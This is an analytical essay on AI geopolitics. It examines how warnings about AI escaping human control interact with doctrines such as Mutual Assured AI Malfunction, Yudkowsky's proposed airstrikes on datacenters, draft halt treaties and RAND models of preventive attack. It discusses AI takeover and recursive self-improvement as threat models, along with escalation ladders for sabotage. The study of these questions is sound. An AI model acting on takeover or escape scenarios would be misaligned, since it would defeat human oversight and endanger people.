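Several readers disagreed with Futerman in the comments on his essay. Stephen Clare objected that Futerman had treated the matter as a choice between narratives and ignored incentives. Clare suggested that states may compete over AI because it promises wealth and military power, and that Aschenbrenner may only have observed this competition. Charlie Harrison similarly said that military and economic motives could matter as much as rhetoric, or more, in turning AI into a security issue.

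Clare also thought that Futerman had been unfair about treaties, which Aschenbrenner does discuss. Aschenbrenner argues that any government worried enough to sign one would also understand that falling a few months behind could mean falling behind for good, so each side would be tempted to break out of the agreement and would expect the other to do the same. Futerman admitted that he had missed the passage. He replied that states which care more about security than dominance might well keep such an agreement, and that even if they didn't, AI need not become a national security project, because ordinary regulation is still available. Clare agreed that Aschenbrenner was too dismissive of cooperation, but he wanted Futerman to show that the national approach was more dangerous on balance than pursuing an agreement, which might also carry risks, such as entrenched authoritarian rule.

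Another commenter suggested that the underlying disagreement may be about how quickly alignment can be solved. Aschenbrenner expects that researchers could solve it within months if they had enough of a lead, and he thinks it matters greatly whether that lead is one or two years or only one or two months. If he is right, winning the race easily could give the winner time to make its system safe, but if he is wrong, the winner gets a system that nobody can control.

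None of this shows whether Aschenbrenner's essay changed anything. In late 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence. Aschenbrenner had called for roughly the same thing a few months earlier, but a commission whose job is to monitor China might have recommended it anyway. Futerman's argument is more convincing as a warning about the effects of national framing once leaders accept it than as an explanation of how their rivalry began.

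### A race that is partly a fiction

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh doubts Aschenbrenner's account of the rivalry. His paper *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), which *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes at length, argues that the story of America and China racing to dominate the world through AI was a fiction from the start and in important ways still is one. There is no race if only one side is trying to win. He finds that almost all promoters of the story's stronger versions are in the West, that these versions do not match how China describes its own AI development, and that many of the promoters profit from investment or lighter regulation. He does recognize a race toward artificial general intelligence, but mostly between American companies.

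However, the fiction could become true. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) endorses his conclusion and warns that China may feel compelled to race if the story becomes widely accepted. If Chinese planners read that America intends to reach superintelligence first and use it to secure lasting dominance, they would be negligent to ignore it. By racing in response, they would confirm what the American authors had said about China.

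Chinese officials do talk about competition, which complicates Ó hÉigeartaigh's case. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes Xi Jinping telling the Politburo in 2018 that China must occupy "the high ground" in core AI technologies. It also quotes a Chinese computer scientist who called AI a strategic commanding height in competition among major powers. But Xi's remarks to the Politburo in 2025 were about advanced chips, basic software and the technology's unprecedented risks. Guo and Zhang say that China wants to protect national development, as well as social stability, from AI threats. A country can compete hard in chips and factories without trying to build a superintelligence first.

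According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), scholars have mostly rejected the phrase "arms race" for AI as a whole because AI is a general-purpose technology, not a weapon. They accept that there could be an arms race in its military uses. The review also describes a model of technology races in which closely matched competitors are especially dangerous. In that model, investing in safety can raise the risk by encouraging developers to release less mature systems sooner.

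An official deciding whether to sabotage a foreign laboratory would need to know whether it belongs to a company trying to beat domestic competitors to a better product or to a state program aimed at world dominance. The two can look the same in satellite images.

### When national framing protects everyone

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells argue that national framing is not always the dangerous kind. They borrow Buzan and Wæver's distinction between positive and negative linkage. Linkage is positive when states agree on what the threat is and what needs protecting, so that one state's precautions also help the others. It is negative when states regard each other as the threat.

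Their main example of positive linkage concerns biological weapons. A government that fears terrorists will use AI to design a pathogen might require developers to limit what their models can do in biology, or tighten the screening of orders for dangerous DNA sequences. It would be acting purely for its own citizens, but foreigners would be safer too because pathogens can spread across borders. Even a measure against a rival can have this effect. If the United States made its AI companies guard their model weights to keep China from copying them, the weights would also be harder for terrorists and criminals to steal.

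Biological weapons also provide a historical parallel. The United States gave up its program in 1969 for its own security, partly to avoid spreading the technology to its adversaries, and states negotiated the Biological Weapons Convention afterwards. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells conclude that national action can be a step toward a global agreement, since it is easier to get one government to act than to begin with a treaty. The case fits poorly with Sears's thesis, because he counted it among the successes of humanity-wide framing even though it began with a national calculation. The success was also incomplete, because the Soviet Union signed the convention and secretly expanded its own program.

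Negative linkage appears when states think mainly about one another. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells expect such states to militarize AI, spend more on the race, take less care and find agreements harder to reach. At the extreme, a state that saw a rival close to building a transformative system might bomb the rival's data centers. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells call this a pre-emptive strike, though it would normally be classed as preventive.

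They say the motive for this strike is to keep the rival from "gaining an insurmountable advantage". The attacker expects the system to work and to obey the rival, and is not worried that it will escape. Their most violent example therefore does not show that warnings about loss of control lead to attack, and a government could make the same decision without having heard such a warning.

A warning that an AI system could overpower humanity still implies that the system would be a formidable weapon for anyone who could control it. A general may dismiss the idea of runaway AI but take that implication very seriously, and scientists who want to frighten governments into caution cannot easily prevent this.

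Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells conclude that the choice of referent object matters less than how a speaker describes the threat and which protective measures follow. That seems right, but their categories do not separate peaceful measures from violent ones. If a government prevented a runaway system by destroying a foreign laboratory, it would have protected every other country, including the one it bombed. Under positive linkage, this would be a national measure that benefits everyone. An attacker could make that argument, and it would sound more generous than a claim of self-defence.

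### Racing and deregulation

A claim about national survival can support extraordinary measures besides sabotage and bombing. For example, a government can decide that losing is so dangerous that it must drop its own precautions. People who would never accept a poorly tested aircraft in peacetime might fly one in a war.

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice", or "win first, tidy up later". Its supporters hold that the national security benefit of each month gained outweighs any harm that oversight would have prevented. Abiri finds the argument in both parties in Washington and at the main AI companies. Senator Ted Cruz said in 2025 that the way to beat China was to innovate faster, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". OpenAI told the government that state AI laws could undermine national security. Anthropic urged federal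 agencies to remove regulatory barriers to rapid deployment, though its chief executive was asking for speed limits a year later.

China has made a milder form of the same trade-off. Its 2023 rules for generative AI dropped a draft requirement that companies obtain a license before release, but kept security assessments and strict controls on content.

Abiri argues that removing safeguards does not give a country a lasting lead in AI. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. A country that removes its safeguards to gain a few months of advantage may go without them for much longer.

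Most of his evidence is what people said in favor of deregulation, and companies have commercial reasons to want lighter rules whatever China does. Warning about China also does not always work. The House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation in May 2025 after its supporters had warned of losing to China, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. In securitization theory, this is a securitizing move that the audience rejected.

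Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that AI companies and safety organizations have used talk of an arms race and of "existential" risk to speed up military use of AI under weaker safety standards. They contrast this with the work of Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had helped build the atomic bomb and later developed methods for judging how much risk from nuclear power a society should accept. Starr proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people and a design target of 0.1. He did this during a real arms race with the Soviet Union, so rivalry does not by itself force a country to abandon such limits.

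Khlaaf and Myers West are persuasive about engineering standards but less so about motives. They group people who want armies to adopt AI quickly with people who want to slow its development, although both may mention extinction. But they identify a use of extinction warnings that the people giving them seldom intend. An official can agree that AI threatens humanity, conclude that it is safest for a trustworthy country to build it first, and cut the testing that might show whether anyone can control it.

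## How doctrines of sabotage use the fear of loss of control

A government that fears a rival's AI can speed up its own work or try to stop the rival's. The best-known proposal for the latter is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) put forward in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, which published the 2023 extinction statement. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Alexandr Wang was then running Scale AI, which prepares training data. *Superintelligence Strategy* combines the scientists' fear of a runaway system with the defence establishment's fear of a stronger enemy.

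### The two halves of MAIM

Under MAIM, a state that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The name echoes Mutual Assured Destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which neither side dares to strike first. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, RAND political scientist Michael Mazarr quotes the central passage before criticizing it: "If the rival state loses control, survival is threatened." According to the passage, survival is equally at stake if the rival keeps control of a powerful AI.

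If either the fear of an accident or the fear of domination can justify sabotage, the rival has no way to reassure anyone. If Beijing tells Washington that its engineers have their new system fully under control, it eases the fear of an accident but confirms the fear of domination. If it says the system is too erratic to use as a weapon, it confirms the fear of an accident. An American official who accepts both justifications can recommend sabotage without finding out which fear is correct.

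A little algebra shows what the argument assumes. Let *p* be the chance that the rival loses control, *E* the harm to the threatened state from an escaped AI, and *D* the harm from being dominated. The expected harm is then

*pE* + (1 − *p*)*D*

If *E* and *D* are equal, the sum is the same whatever *p* is, so a rival that spends heavily on safety gains no protection from attack. But the two harms are not equal. Jason Ross Arnold points out in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that an "existential threat" in national security can mean a country's loss of power, which is bad but "not quite as bad as species death". If extinction is worse than subjection, a careful rival is less dangerous than a careless one, and a threatened state has reason to treat them differently. MAIM obscures the difference between the two harms by using the word "survival"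 for both.

The fear that a rival will use AI to dominate other states could support most of the doctrine by itself, because it is a reason to sabotage the rival's project even if nobody doubts the rival can control its AI. The fear that an AI system will escape could not support the doctrine as easily, because a system can escape from a domestic laboratory as well as a foreign one.

The attacks form an escalation ladder. It starts with covert, narrow attacks, such as degrading a training run, moves up to open cyberattacks and physical attacks on data centers, and ends with wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Starting low gives the other side a chance to back down.

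The main red line is intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research without people and design their own successors. David Abecassis's *Refining MAIM* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quotes Hendrycks's example of thousands of AIs doing fully automated research, which Hendrycks expects would take months and be visible to outsiders. Recursion suits the doctrine because both fears are strongest at that point. A small lead could quickly become decisive, and people would be supervising the work least.

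### Alarmed allies and the claim of self-defence

Hendrycks and Khoja answered the critics in September 2025 in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They write that if a state begins a recursion, "even allies would justifiably be gravely concerned", since a loss of control would threaten them too. This is the clearest case of loss of control giving states a reason for alarm that the fear of domination does not. Britain might be content with American dominance, but it would have no reason to welcome an American system that nobody could stop.

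In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) had called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the description fits the pursuit of total dominance, and that threatening to sabotage such a project is self-defence because it protects the balance of power. They call the threat proportionate when a rival is "bidding for complete power". This argument for self-defence does not mention loss of control, which would fit badly because a laboratory's catastrophic mistake is not a bid for power.

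They concede that governments do not yet regard building superintelligence as a grave escalation. But they argue that norms change, and that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930. They expect that as security experts grasp the danger, disruption "in the name of self-preservation" will become more acceptable, and states will then have little trouble justifying it at home and abroad.

In securitization theory's terms, Hendrycks and his co-authors are forecasting that an audience will accept extraordinary measures, and they want it to accept them. The referent object, or what is said to be under threat, is mainly the state, though the loss-of-control part of the argument adds humanity. Hendrycks and his co-authors command no forces, so Floyd would class their proposal as a securitizing request. They address officials in Washington first, but they have also tried to reach the public. TIME's *The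 Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* presents MAIM to general readers as a way to "maintain strategic advantage" and restrain rivals, which is a more national aim than preventing extinction.

Measures at the bottom of the escalation ladder may need little acceptance from an audience. Hendrycks and Khoja write that intelligence agencies and cyber commands already spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it, and "do not need much excuse". If so, warnings about loss of control would make the most difference for measures such as a missile strike on a civilian building, which a president has to justify to voters and allies.

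Hendrycks and Khoja would object that this makes MAIM sound like a plan for war. They say that states will want to sabotage a rival's superintelligence project with or without a doctrine, and that clear thresholds, inspections and gradual escalation would make the impulse less dangerous. They compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program, which they call "preemption", although most of those efforts were preventive by the usual definition. Their point about motives is fair, but it leaves open whether a doctrine that presents such attacks as justified would make officials more willing to attack.

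### Fear of domination and fear of escape

The two fears can lead to the same air strike, but they give different advice about almost everything else.

| Question | Fear of domination | Fear of escaped AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who has a motive to act? | The leading state's rivals | Everyone, including its allies |
| Does stealing the system help? | Yes, it narrows the gap | No, it creates a second dangerous copy |
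| Can the attacker keep its own project? | Yes | Only if it can show that the project is safer |
| What would reassure the attacker? | Equal capability or shared control | Proof that people can control the system, or a general halt |
| What does a delay achieve? | Time to catch up | Time to solve alignment, if anyone uses it |

A defender of MAIM, commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, suggests that stealing a model's weights is arguably a form of maiming, because it reduces the thief's disadvantage. But a thief who believed the model might escape would be acquiring something they considered dangerous. The commenter lists a large capability gap and a high perceived risk of lost control as separate incentives to attack, so either could be enough.

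The two motives also lead to different conclusions about poisoning a rival's model. Poisoning might spoil a weapon, but a state worried about unpredictable behavior would have good reason not to corrupt the system further.

An attacker's own AI research would be some evidence of its real motive. If a state bombed a foreign data center, citing the danger of runaway AI, and then started recursive self-improvement in its own laboratories, its stated reason would be hard to believe. It might argue that its engineers were more careful, but the other state's engineers presumably also believed that they were the more careful ones.

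### A halt backed by force

Proposals to stop superintelligence altogether justify force mainly by the risk of losing control of it. The most famous is *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, a 2023 essay for *Time* by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI. He called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries. If intelligence reports showed a country outside the agreement building a large cluster of AI chips, he wrote, states should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" and should fear a shooting war less than a breach of the moratorium.

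Yudkowsky rejects the fear of domination almost entirely. He describes superhuman AI as a technology that "can have no true owner", so it does not matter to him which country builds it. He wants the United States to show China that it is not seeking an advantage, and writes, "Frame nothing as a conflict between national interests". The essay is therefore an exception to the pattern in which talk of bombing goes with talk of an enemy. It argues for an air strike on behalf of all humanity and expresses no hostility toward the people who would be bombed.

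The response focused on nuclear war. Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* complained that Yudkowsky wanted readers to fear a hypothetical AI more than the war his policy would probably cause. Yudkowsky did not propose using nuclear weapons, but he wrote that nuclear-armed allies should be willing to run "some risk of nuclear exchange" to prevent large training runs. The headline condenses his further statement that diplomats should rank preventing extinction by AI above preventing a full nuclear exchange.

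*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) offers a milder answer. It accepts that building superintelligence would probably cause conflict, but suggests that once leaders understood the danger, the prospect of conflict might be "enforcement enough". This works only if leaders are rational and share a view of the risk. A government that thought the scientists were exaggerating would see a chance to get ahead while everyone else had stopped.

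In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose title states their conclusion about any superintelligence built with something like present methods. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) start from that claim in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* and draft a treaty that might follow from it. They give misalignment and AI takeover as the main reasons for a halt, but write that even a 10 percent chance of extinction would justify one.

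Their agreement would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP (arithmetic operations) and monitor those above 10²². Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. The United States and China would lead the coalition and accept the same limits. Enforcement would begin with diplomacy and sanctions, and countries could then use other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the development of superintelligence. The notes on an article headed "Protective Actions" treat air strikes as a last resort and provide for review to prevent abuse. The language is more restrained than Yudkowsky's, but it also permits air strikes.

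The limits rule out AI systems far weaker than any that could plausibly take over the world. By the estimates Scher and colleagues use, training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, took about four times the permitted computation. They chose a low limit because nobody knows where the danger begins and because better algorithms let developers do more with the same computation each year. A low limit is sensible for inspections, but if it were used to justify force, the coalition would be acting long before a dangerous machine existed. It would also have to judge when an ordinary violation became an attempt at superintelligence.

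Critics may also worry that the draft could lead to authoritarian government, since it would track chips and researchers. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse because it could leave between one and ten people in control of an aligned superintelligence. Their reply relies on the fear of domination, which they also expect to win support for the draft from states that care little about misalignment.

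### Sabotage as enforcement

Some MIRI researchers write about sabotage without recommending it. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) compare four possible futures, including a "Threat of Sabotage" regime that resembles MAIM. They say that either a rival's strategic advantage or its misaligned AI could motivate the attacks. They rate the risk of war in this regime as high and the risk of lost control as medium, and they rate both risks as low under an internationally agreed halt.

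Barnett and Scher also point out that the regime could work as intended and still end in catastrophe. If Washington and Beijing somehow convinced each other that neither would seek dominance, the main strategic reason for sabotage would disappear. American and Chinese companies might then rush toward superintelligence for profit and build something misaligned.

A treaty changes who has consented to the use of force. Suppose the United States and China both sign the draft agreement and inspectors find a hidden Chinese data center. An American strike would enforce a rule that China had accepted and that also bound American laboratories. If the data center belonged to a country that had refused to sign, the strike would impose a rule which that country had rejected. In its most basic form, MAIM has no shared rule, and each state decides for itself when it is threatened enough to act.

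A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* objected on this ground, pointing out that Yudkowsky would permit attacks on countries whether or not they had signed. This goes well beyond enforcing a treaty against its members. The best answer is that a country building an uncontrollable system also acts without consent, because it imposes the risk on billions of people who never agreed to it, and that a treaty any state could escape by not signing would protect nobody. It is a separate question whether international law could accept this argument.

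Enforcement and unilateral attack may be hard to separate in practice. Hendrycks and Khoja say the more stable forms of MAIM would include verification, and that wary rivals would accept a halt only if somebody could detect and stop violations. The draft agreement relies heavily on American and Chinese spies as well as inspectors. Both governments would still have the target lists if the coalition broke down.

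### Could the threats work?

Many critics of MAIM doubt that its threats would be credible. According to Mazarr's summary of the RAND commentary, neither superpower could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney add that the victim might retaliate. In 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike, so Chinese leaders could decide that American dominance was a smaller risk than retaliation.

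Abecassis argues that sabotage would mostly delay AI projects. Engineers who discover tampering in a training run can return to an earlier saved version. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear equipment, probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In tabletop exercises Abecassis has observed, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both projects but didn't stop them. To deter a state that believed it was competing for survival, an attacker would probably have to threaten things unrelated to AI, which would raise the danger of a wider war.

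Hendrycks and Khoja think the critics underestimate how vulnerable AI projects are to sabotage. Advanced projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centers too large and hot to bury easily, and they depend on fragile supply chains. Sabotage can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined rival, because the rival would have to divert money from research to protection. If the rival protected its data centers and refused to negotiate, others would have "ample confirmation" of its belligerent intentions.

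The last of these points is dangerous. A company might protect a data center against terrorists or thieves who want a model's weights. Good security could also help contain an AI system trying to escape. If rivals read such precautions as proof of aggression, a company that took loss of control seriously would look more threatening than a careless one.

States may also misjudge how advanced a rival's AI is. Arnold describes American analysts who see China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud-computing service and conclude that China is close to superintelligence. They could instead miss a real breakthrough, because better algorithms may matter more than chips or buildings. DeepSeek-R1 surprised senior American officials in January 2025. Each side might then conclude that it should attack first.

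Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous and that MAIM would encourage inspections. But Abecassis calls this reasoning circular. A state needs inspections to know when a rival has crossed the line, and under MAIM it would obtain them by threatening to attack if the rival crosses it. The state could avoid this problem by threatening other targets, but that would be a much more aggressive policy.

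Loss of control makes the observation problem worse, because outsiders can judge a project's size far more easily than whether its engineers still control it. A government that attacked out of fear that control had been lost would know least about whether it had, which is the fact meant to justify the attack.

The red line is also unclear. Wildeford and Delaney compare it unfavorably with a nuclear launch, which happens at a definite moment. Research automation can increase gradually, so there may be no specific day when AI goes from assisting research to recursively improving itself. Abecassis adds that recursive self-improvement might happen too fast for anyone to respond.

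Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give it months or years, and that deterrence can tolerate some vagueness. American generals have never specified exactly which cyberattack would bring nuclear retaliation, yet nobody has taken down the power grid. A rival could also learn from early, limited sabotage that it had gone too far. This is reasonable when the rival knows who attacked and why. But Hendrycks and Khoja also say that MAIM works without attribution, and a rival that doesn't know why its equipment failed is unlikely to take the failure as a warning.

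Abecassis would draw the line earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in data centers, which outsiders can monitor more easily. That would give states more time and reduce the chance of a panicked decision. It would also mean threatening chip factories and data centers years before anyone could tell whether they would produce a system that escaped human control.

### What Delaney's 25 percent measures

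Oscar Delaney has put numbers on the dispute. Delaney (2025), in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, takes the United States as the leader in AI and China as the possible saboteur, and splits MAIM into three premises:

1. China will expect to be almost totally disempowered if the United States alone develops superintelligence (70 percent).
2. If so, China will take action that delays American AI by at least six months (60 percent).
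3. If both are true, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war (60 percent).

Multiplying them gives

0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.252

or about 25 percent. Delaney describes this as the chance that the dynamics of MAIM will slow AI by at least six months. It is not the chance of war. A war is one of the ways in which MAIM could fail, and the 25 percent covers only cases in which the United States gives way.

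The description is slightly imprecise, because the second premise already includes a six-month delay. On Delaney's figures, the chance of a delay through Chinese action is 0.7 × 0.6, or 42 percent. The full product is the chance that China causes the delay and the United States then backs down. The chance that China causes the delay and the United States does not back down is 0.42 × 0.4, or about 17 percent. That figure is more relevant to the risk of war, but it isn't a probability of war. The United States might repair the damage and continue, and the Chinese action might have been a cyberattack that never became public.

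The numbers are personal judgments, so the decimals mean little. The structure of the argument is more useful because it shows where fear of loss of control enters. Delaney lists a possible takeover by misaligned superintelligence, alongside American dominance, as a reason for the first premise, but does not give it a separate probability. If scientists' warnings raised the probability of that premise from 70 to 80 percent and changed nothing else, the chance of Chinese action would rise from 42 to 48 percent. But the same warnings could make Washington more willing to compromise, which would raise the probability of the third premise. Delaney thinks that a China worried enough to attack would probably accept limits on its own AI in return for a slowdown, and that this would make an American retreat more likely.

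Delaney also suggests what people should do if they prefer MAIM to an American race for superintelligence, such as making China more aware of the risks of racing. Warnings about AI would then be a deliberate part of the deterrent, since a government that did not fear the technology would have no reason to threaten anyone over it. Delaney does not endorse MAIM outright, and says the choice depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how hard alignment is and how much one minds sharing the future with China.

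### No known government doctrine

No government is known to have adopted MAIM, or any doctrine of attacking foreign laboratories to prevent a loss of control. Mazarr, who prefers a strategy of restraint and resilience, finds that neither the American nor the Chinese government seems to be thinking this way. American officials assume the United States is ahead and can stay ahead. Most reports on Chinese official views describe a gradual competition, in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. Scher and colleagues say the political will for their treaty does not yet exist.

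A plan for covert sabotage would not show up in this evidence. Cyber commands may well have studied how to disable a rival's data centers, since disabling infrastructure is part of their job. But a command could have such a plan without having decided that a runaway AI would be a reason to use it.

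## When a warning makes attack more attractive, and when less

A state that could sabotage a rival's AI project will usually do so only if its leaders expect to be better off afterwards. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025), two researchers at the American research organization RAND, examine what might lead leaders to expect this. They assume that rapid progress continues toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can match or exceed people across a broad range of tasks. They leave the technical forecasts to others and ask whether AGI could tempt states into war.

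### Four variables and a low probability

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes the four variables of the RAND framework in *Import AI 430*, an issue of his newsletter on AI research:

- the kind of shift in the balance of power that leaders expect;
- how well each preventive strategy would work;
- what each strategy would cost;
- whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable, either as war or as excessive demands once the rival is stronger.

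The pressure to attack is greatest when leaders expect a large shift in power that will leave them at the mercy of a hostile rival and believe that force can stop it without unacceptable consequences. Burdette and Demelash analyzed three scenarios and concluded that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, a conclusion retained in the final version of their study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. This is a qualitative judgment based on general ideas about preventive war, since no state has yet fought over AGI.

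MAIM is mostly about trailing states sabotaging the leader, but Burdette and Demelash think a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. If the United States had AGI and attacked China because China was about to get it too, it would be trying to preserve a monopoly. If neither country had AGI and China attacked because the United States was getting close, China would be trying to prevent one. A country that already has AGI has seen what it can do, and its AI may make an attack easier, while a country without AGI would have to start a war based on a forecast of what AGI could do.

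The framework concerns power, and none of its four variables is the chance that somebody loses control of the AI. It would apply equally well to a perfectly obedient machine. But a state defending a monopoly could say it knows from experience how dangerous AGI is, and that a latecomer in a hurry will handle it badly. This might be true, but it would also serve the state's interest in keeping its monopoly.

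### Clark's dilemma

According to the RAND study, attack is most likely if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting advantage for whoever develops it first. If AI spreads slowly through armies and economies, a country that is behind can hope to catch up. The danger therefore depends partly on leaders' beliefs, which briefings can change.

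Clark describes a dilemma for anyone who works on AI policy. They can explain to policymakers that powerful AI may change the world completely, or they can mostly avoid the subject and hope that the machines bring stability when they arrive. He expects most people to say that keeping leaders uninformed is crazy, but after reading the RAND study he does not think that answer is certain to be right. His own chief executive, Amodei, is among those explaining the potential changes to policymakers. In RAND exercises described in *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), participants who thought AGI gave the first country an advantage also wanted a more aggressive response.

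Clark writes about belief in AI's power, whereas a loss-of-control warning concerns whether anyone can direct that power. An official could accept one idea and reject the other, but officials tend to hear both in the same briefing.

Matthew Rendall, Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that policymakers with no experience of superintelligence are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. They find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. Such complacency may reduce the risk of preventive war, but it may also lead states to underestimate the risk that an AI escapes.

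Disbelief may not last, however. Rendall and colleagues point out that the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and they think a state might do so again to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, especially if the rival's AI were visibly going through an intelligence explosion. A government that had ignored the subject until then would have very little time to learn about it, judge it and decide whether to attack. Silence might therefore postpone the danger to the worst possible moment, which is a good reason to prefer informed leaders despite Clark's doubts.

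### A worked example

A small calculation shows how the same warning can push toward attack or away from it. The formula and its numbers are invented for illustration, and none of them is an estimate. A state gains from attacking a rival's AI project when

*s* × *b* × *L* × [*r* + (1 − *r*)*k*] > *C*

The letters stand for the following:

- *s* is the chance that the attack averts the danger;
- *b* is the chance that the rival will build the system if nobody attacks;
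- *L* is the loss to the threatened state if the danger comes true;
- *r* is the chance that the rival loses control;
- *k* is the chance that the rival, if it keeps control, uses the system to dominate others;
- *C* is the cost of attacking, including the risk of escalation.

The square brackets combine the two fears behind MAIM, with *r* for escape and (1 − *r*)*k* for domination.

Let *L* be 100, *s* 0.5 and *C* 20, and suppose at first that the rival is certain to build the system, so *b* is 1. For a trusted rival, *k* might be 0.1. If the threatened state thinks loss of control is unlikely and puts *r* at 0.05, the left side is

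0.5 × 1 × 100 × [0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1] = 7.25

This is well below 20, so the state leaves the project alone. Scientists then persuade the state that *r* is 0.5. The table shows how this warning changes the state's view of a trusted rival and of a feared one, for which *k* is 0.9. In the last column, the rival also believes the warning, and *b* has fallen to 0.3.

| | *r* = 0.05, *b* = 1 | *r* = 0.5, *b* = 1 | *r* = 0.5, *b* = 0.3 |
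|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted rival (*k* = 0.1) | 7.25 | 27.5 | 8.25 |
| Feared rival (*k* = 0.9) | 45.25 | 47.5 | 14.25 |

The warning makes attacking the trusted rival seem worthwhile when it would otherwise be pointless. Attacking the feared rival already seemed worthwhile, and the warning adds only 2.25. A state that fully expects to be dominated has little more to fear. The warning even reduces its fear of domination, because a country that loses control of its AI can't use it to rule anybody. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) similarly argue in *Against racing to AGI* that a decisive advantage requires somebody to stay in control of the leading systems, which an intelligence explosion makes less likely.

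The warning changes the decision about the trusted rival only if *C* is between 7.25 and 27.5, and about the feared rival only if *C* is between 45.25 and 47.5. At a lower *C* the state would attack even without the warning, and at a higher *C* it would not attack even with it. An untraceable cyberattack may have a *C* below the range, and a missile strike on a nuclear power will probably have one above it.

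The calculation probably exaggerates the danger to trusted countries. Britain could ask to inspect an American laboratory, and bombing one would lose it its most important alliance, so its *C* would be enormous. The countries most exposed to the effect are those with middling relations, which have no particular quarrel but cannot inspect each other's projects.

In the last column, attack is no longer worthwhile against either rival. The warning has made the system look just as dangerous as before, but the builder has heard it too and will probably stop. At *r* = 0.5, the threatened state must put the chance that the builder carries on below about 73 percent for a trusted rival to be safe from attack, and below about 42 percent for a feared one. This is the threatened state's estimate, so a builder that had stopped but could not show it would still be a target.

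The effect of a warning may therefore depend greatly on whether it persuades the builder or the attacker first. If the builder is convinced early, the attacker has less to fear by the time it decides. If the attacker is convinced first, it sees a reckless project and no sign that anyone will stop it. Scientists who publish a warning cannot control this order, since American and Chinese officials can read the same essay on the same day.

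### Two weak points in the formula

The formula counts extinction and subjection as equal losses, which makes the warning look less important for a feared rival than it may be. Suppose that losing control counts as a loss of 1,000 and being dominated as a loss of 100. Raising *r* from 0.05 to 0.5 then increases the left side for the feared rival from 67.75 to 272.5. But the left side for the trusted rival is 29.75 even before the warning. That already exceeds a *C* of 20, so the state would gain by attacking a trusted rival over a 5 percent risk of an accident. If extinction is given this much weight and *C* stays at 20, the formula favors attacking almost anyone. The loss from a nuclear war would also have to be set much higher than 20.

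Using a single value for *s* is another simplification, and it favors attack. Destroying a Chinese laboratory might keep China from dominating anyone for several years, which would be a success if Chinese dominance was the fear. But it would not stop another country, or a company in the attacker's own country, from building a system that escapes. Someone concerned only about loss of control should therefore use a lower *s* than someone who fears Chinese dominance, unless the attack is part of a wider effort to stop everyone from building such systems.

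RAND's advice on preventing attacks concerns *s* as well as *C*. The passage that Clark quotes recommends dispersed, hardened and redundant data centers, so that an attack on a few sites could not cripple a country's work on AGI. This would make an attack less attractive whatever leaders believed about AI. But a government that wants to protect its models from theft has a reason to concentrate its data centers instead. Katzke and Futerman point out in *The Manhattan Trap* that extreme security measures probably require extreme centralization, which makes a project more vulnerable to a single military attack.

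### Promises of restraint

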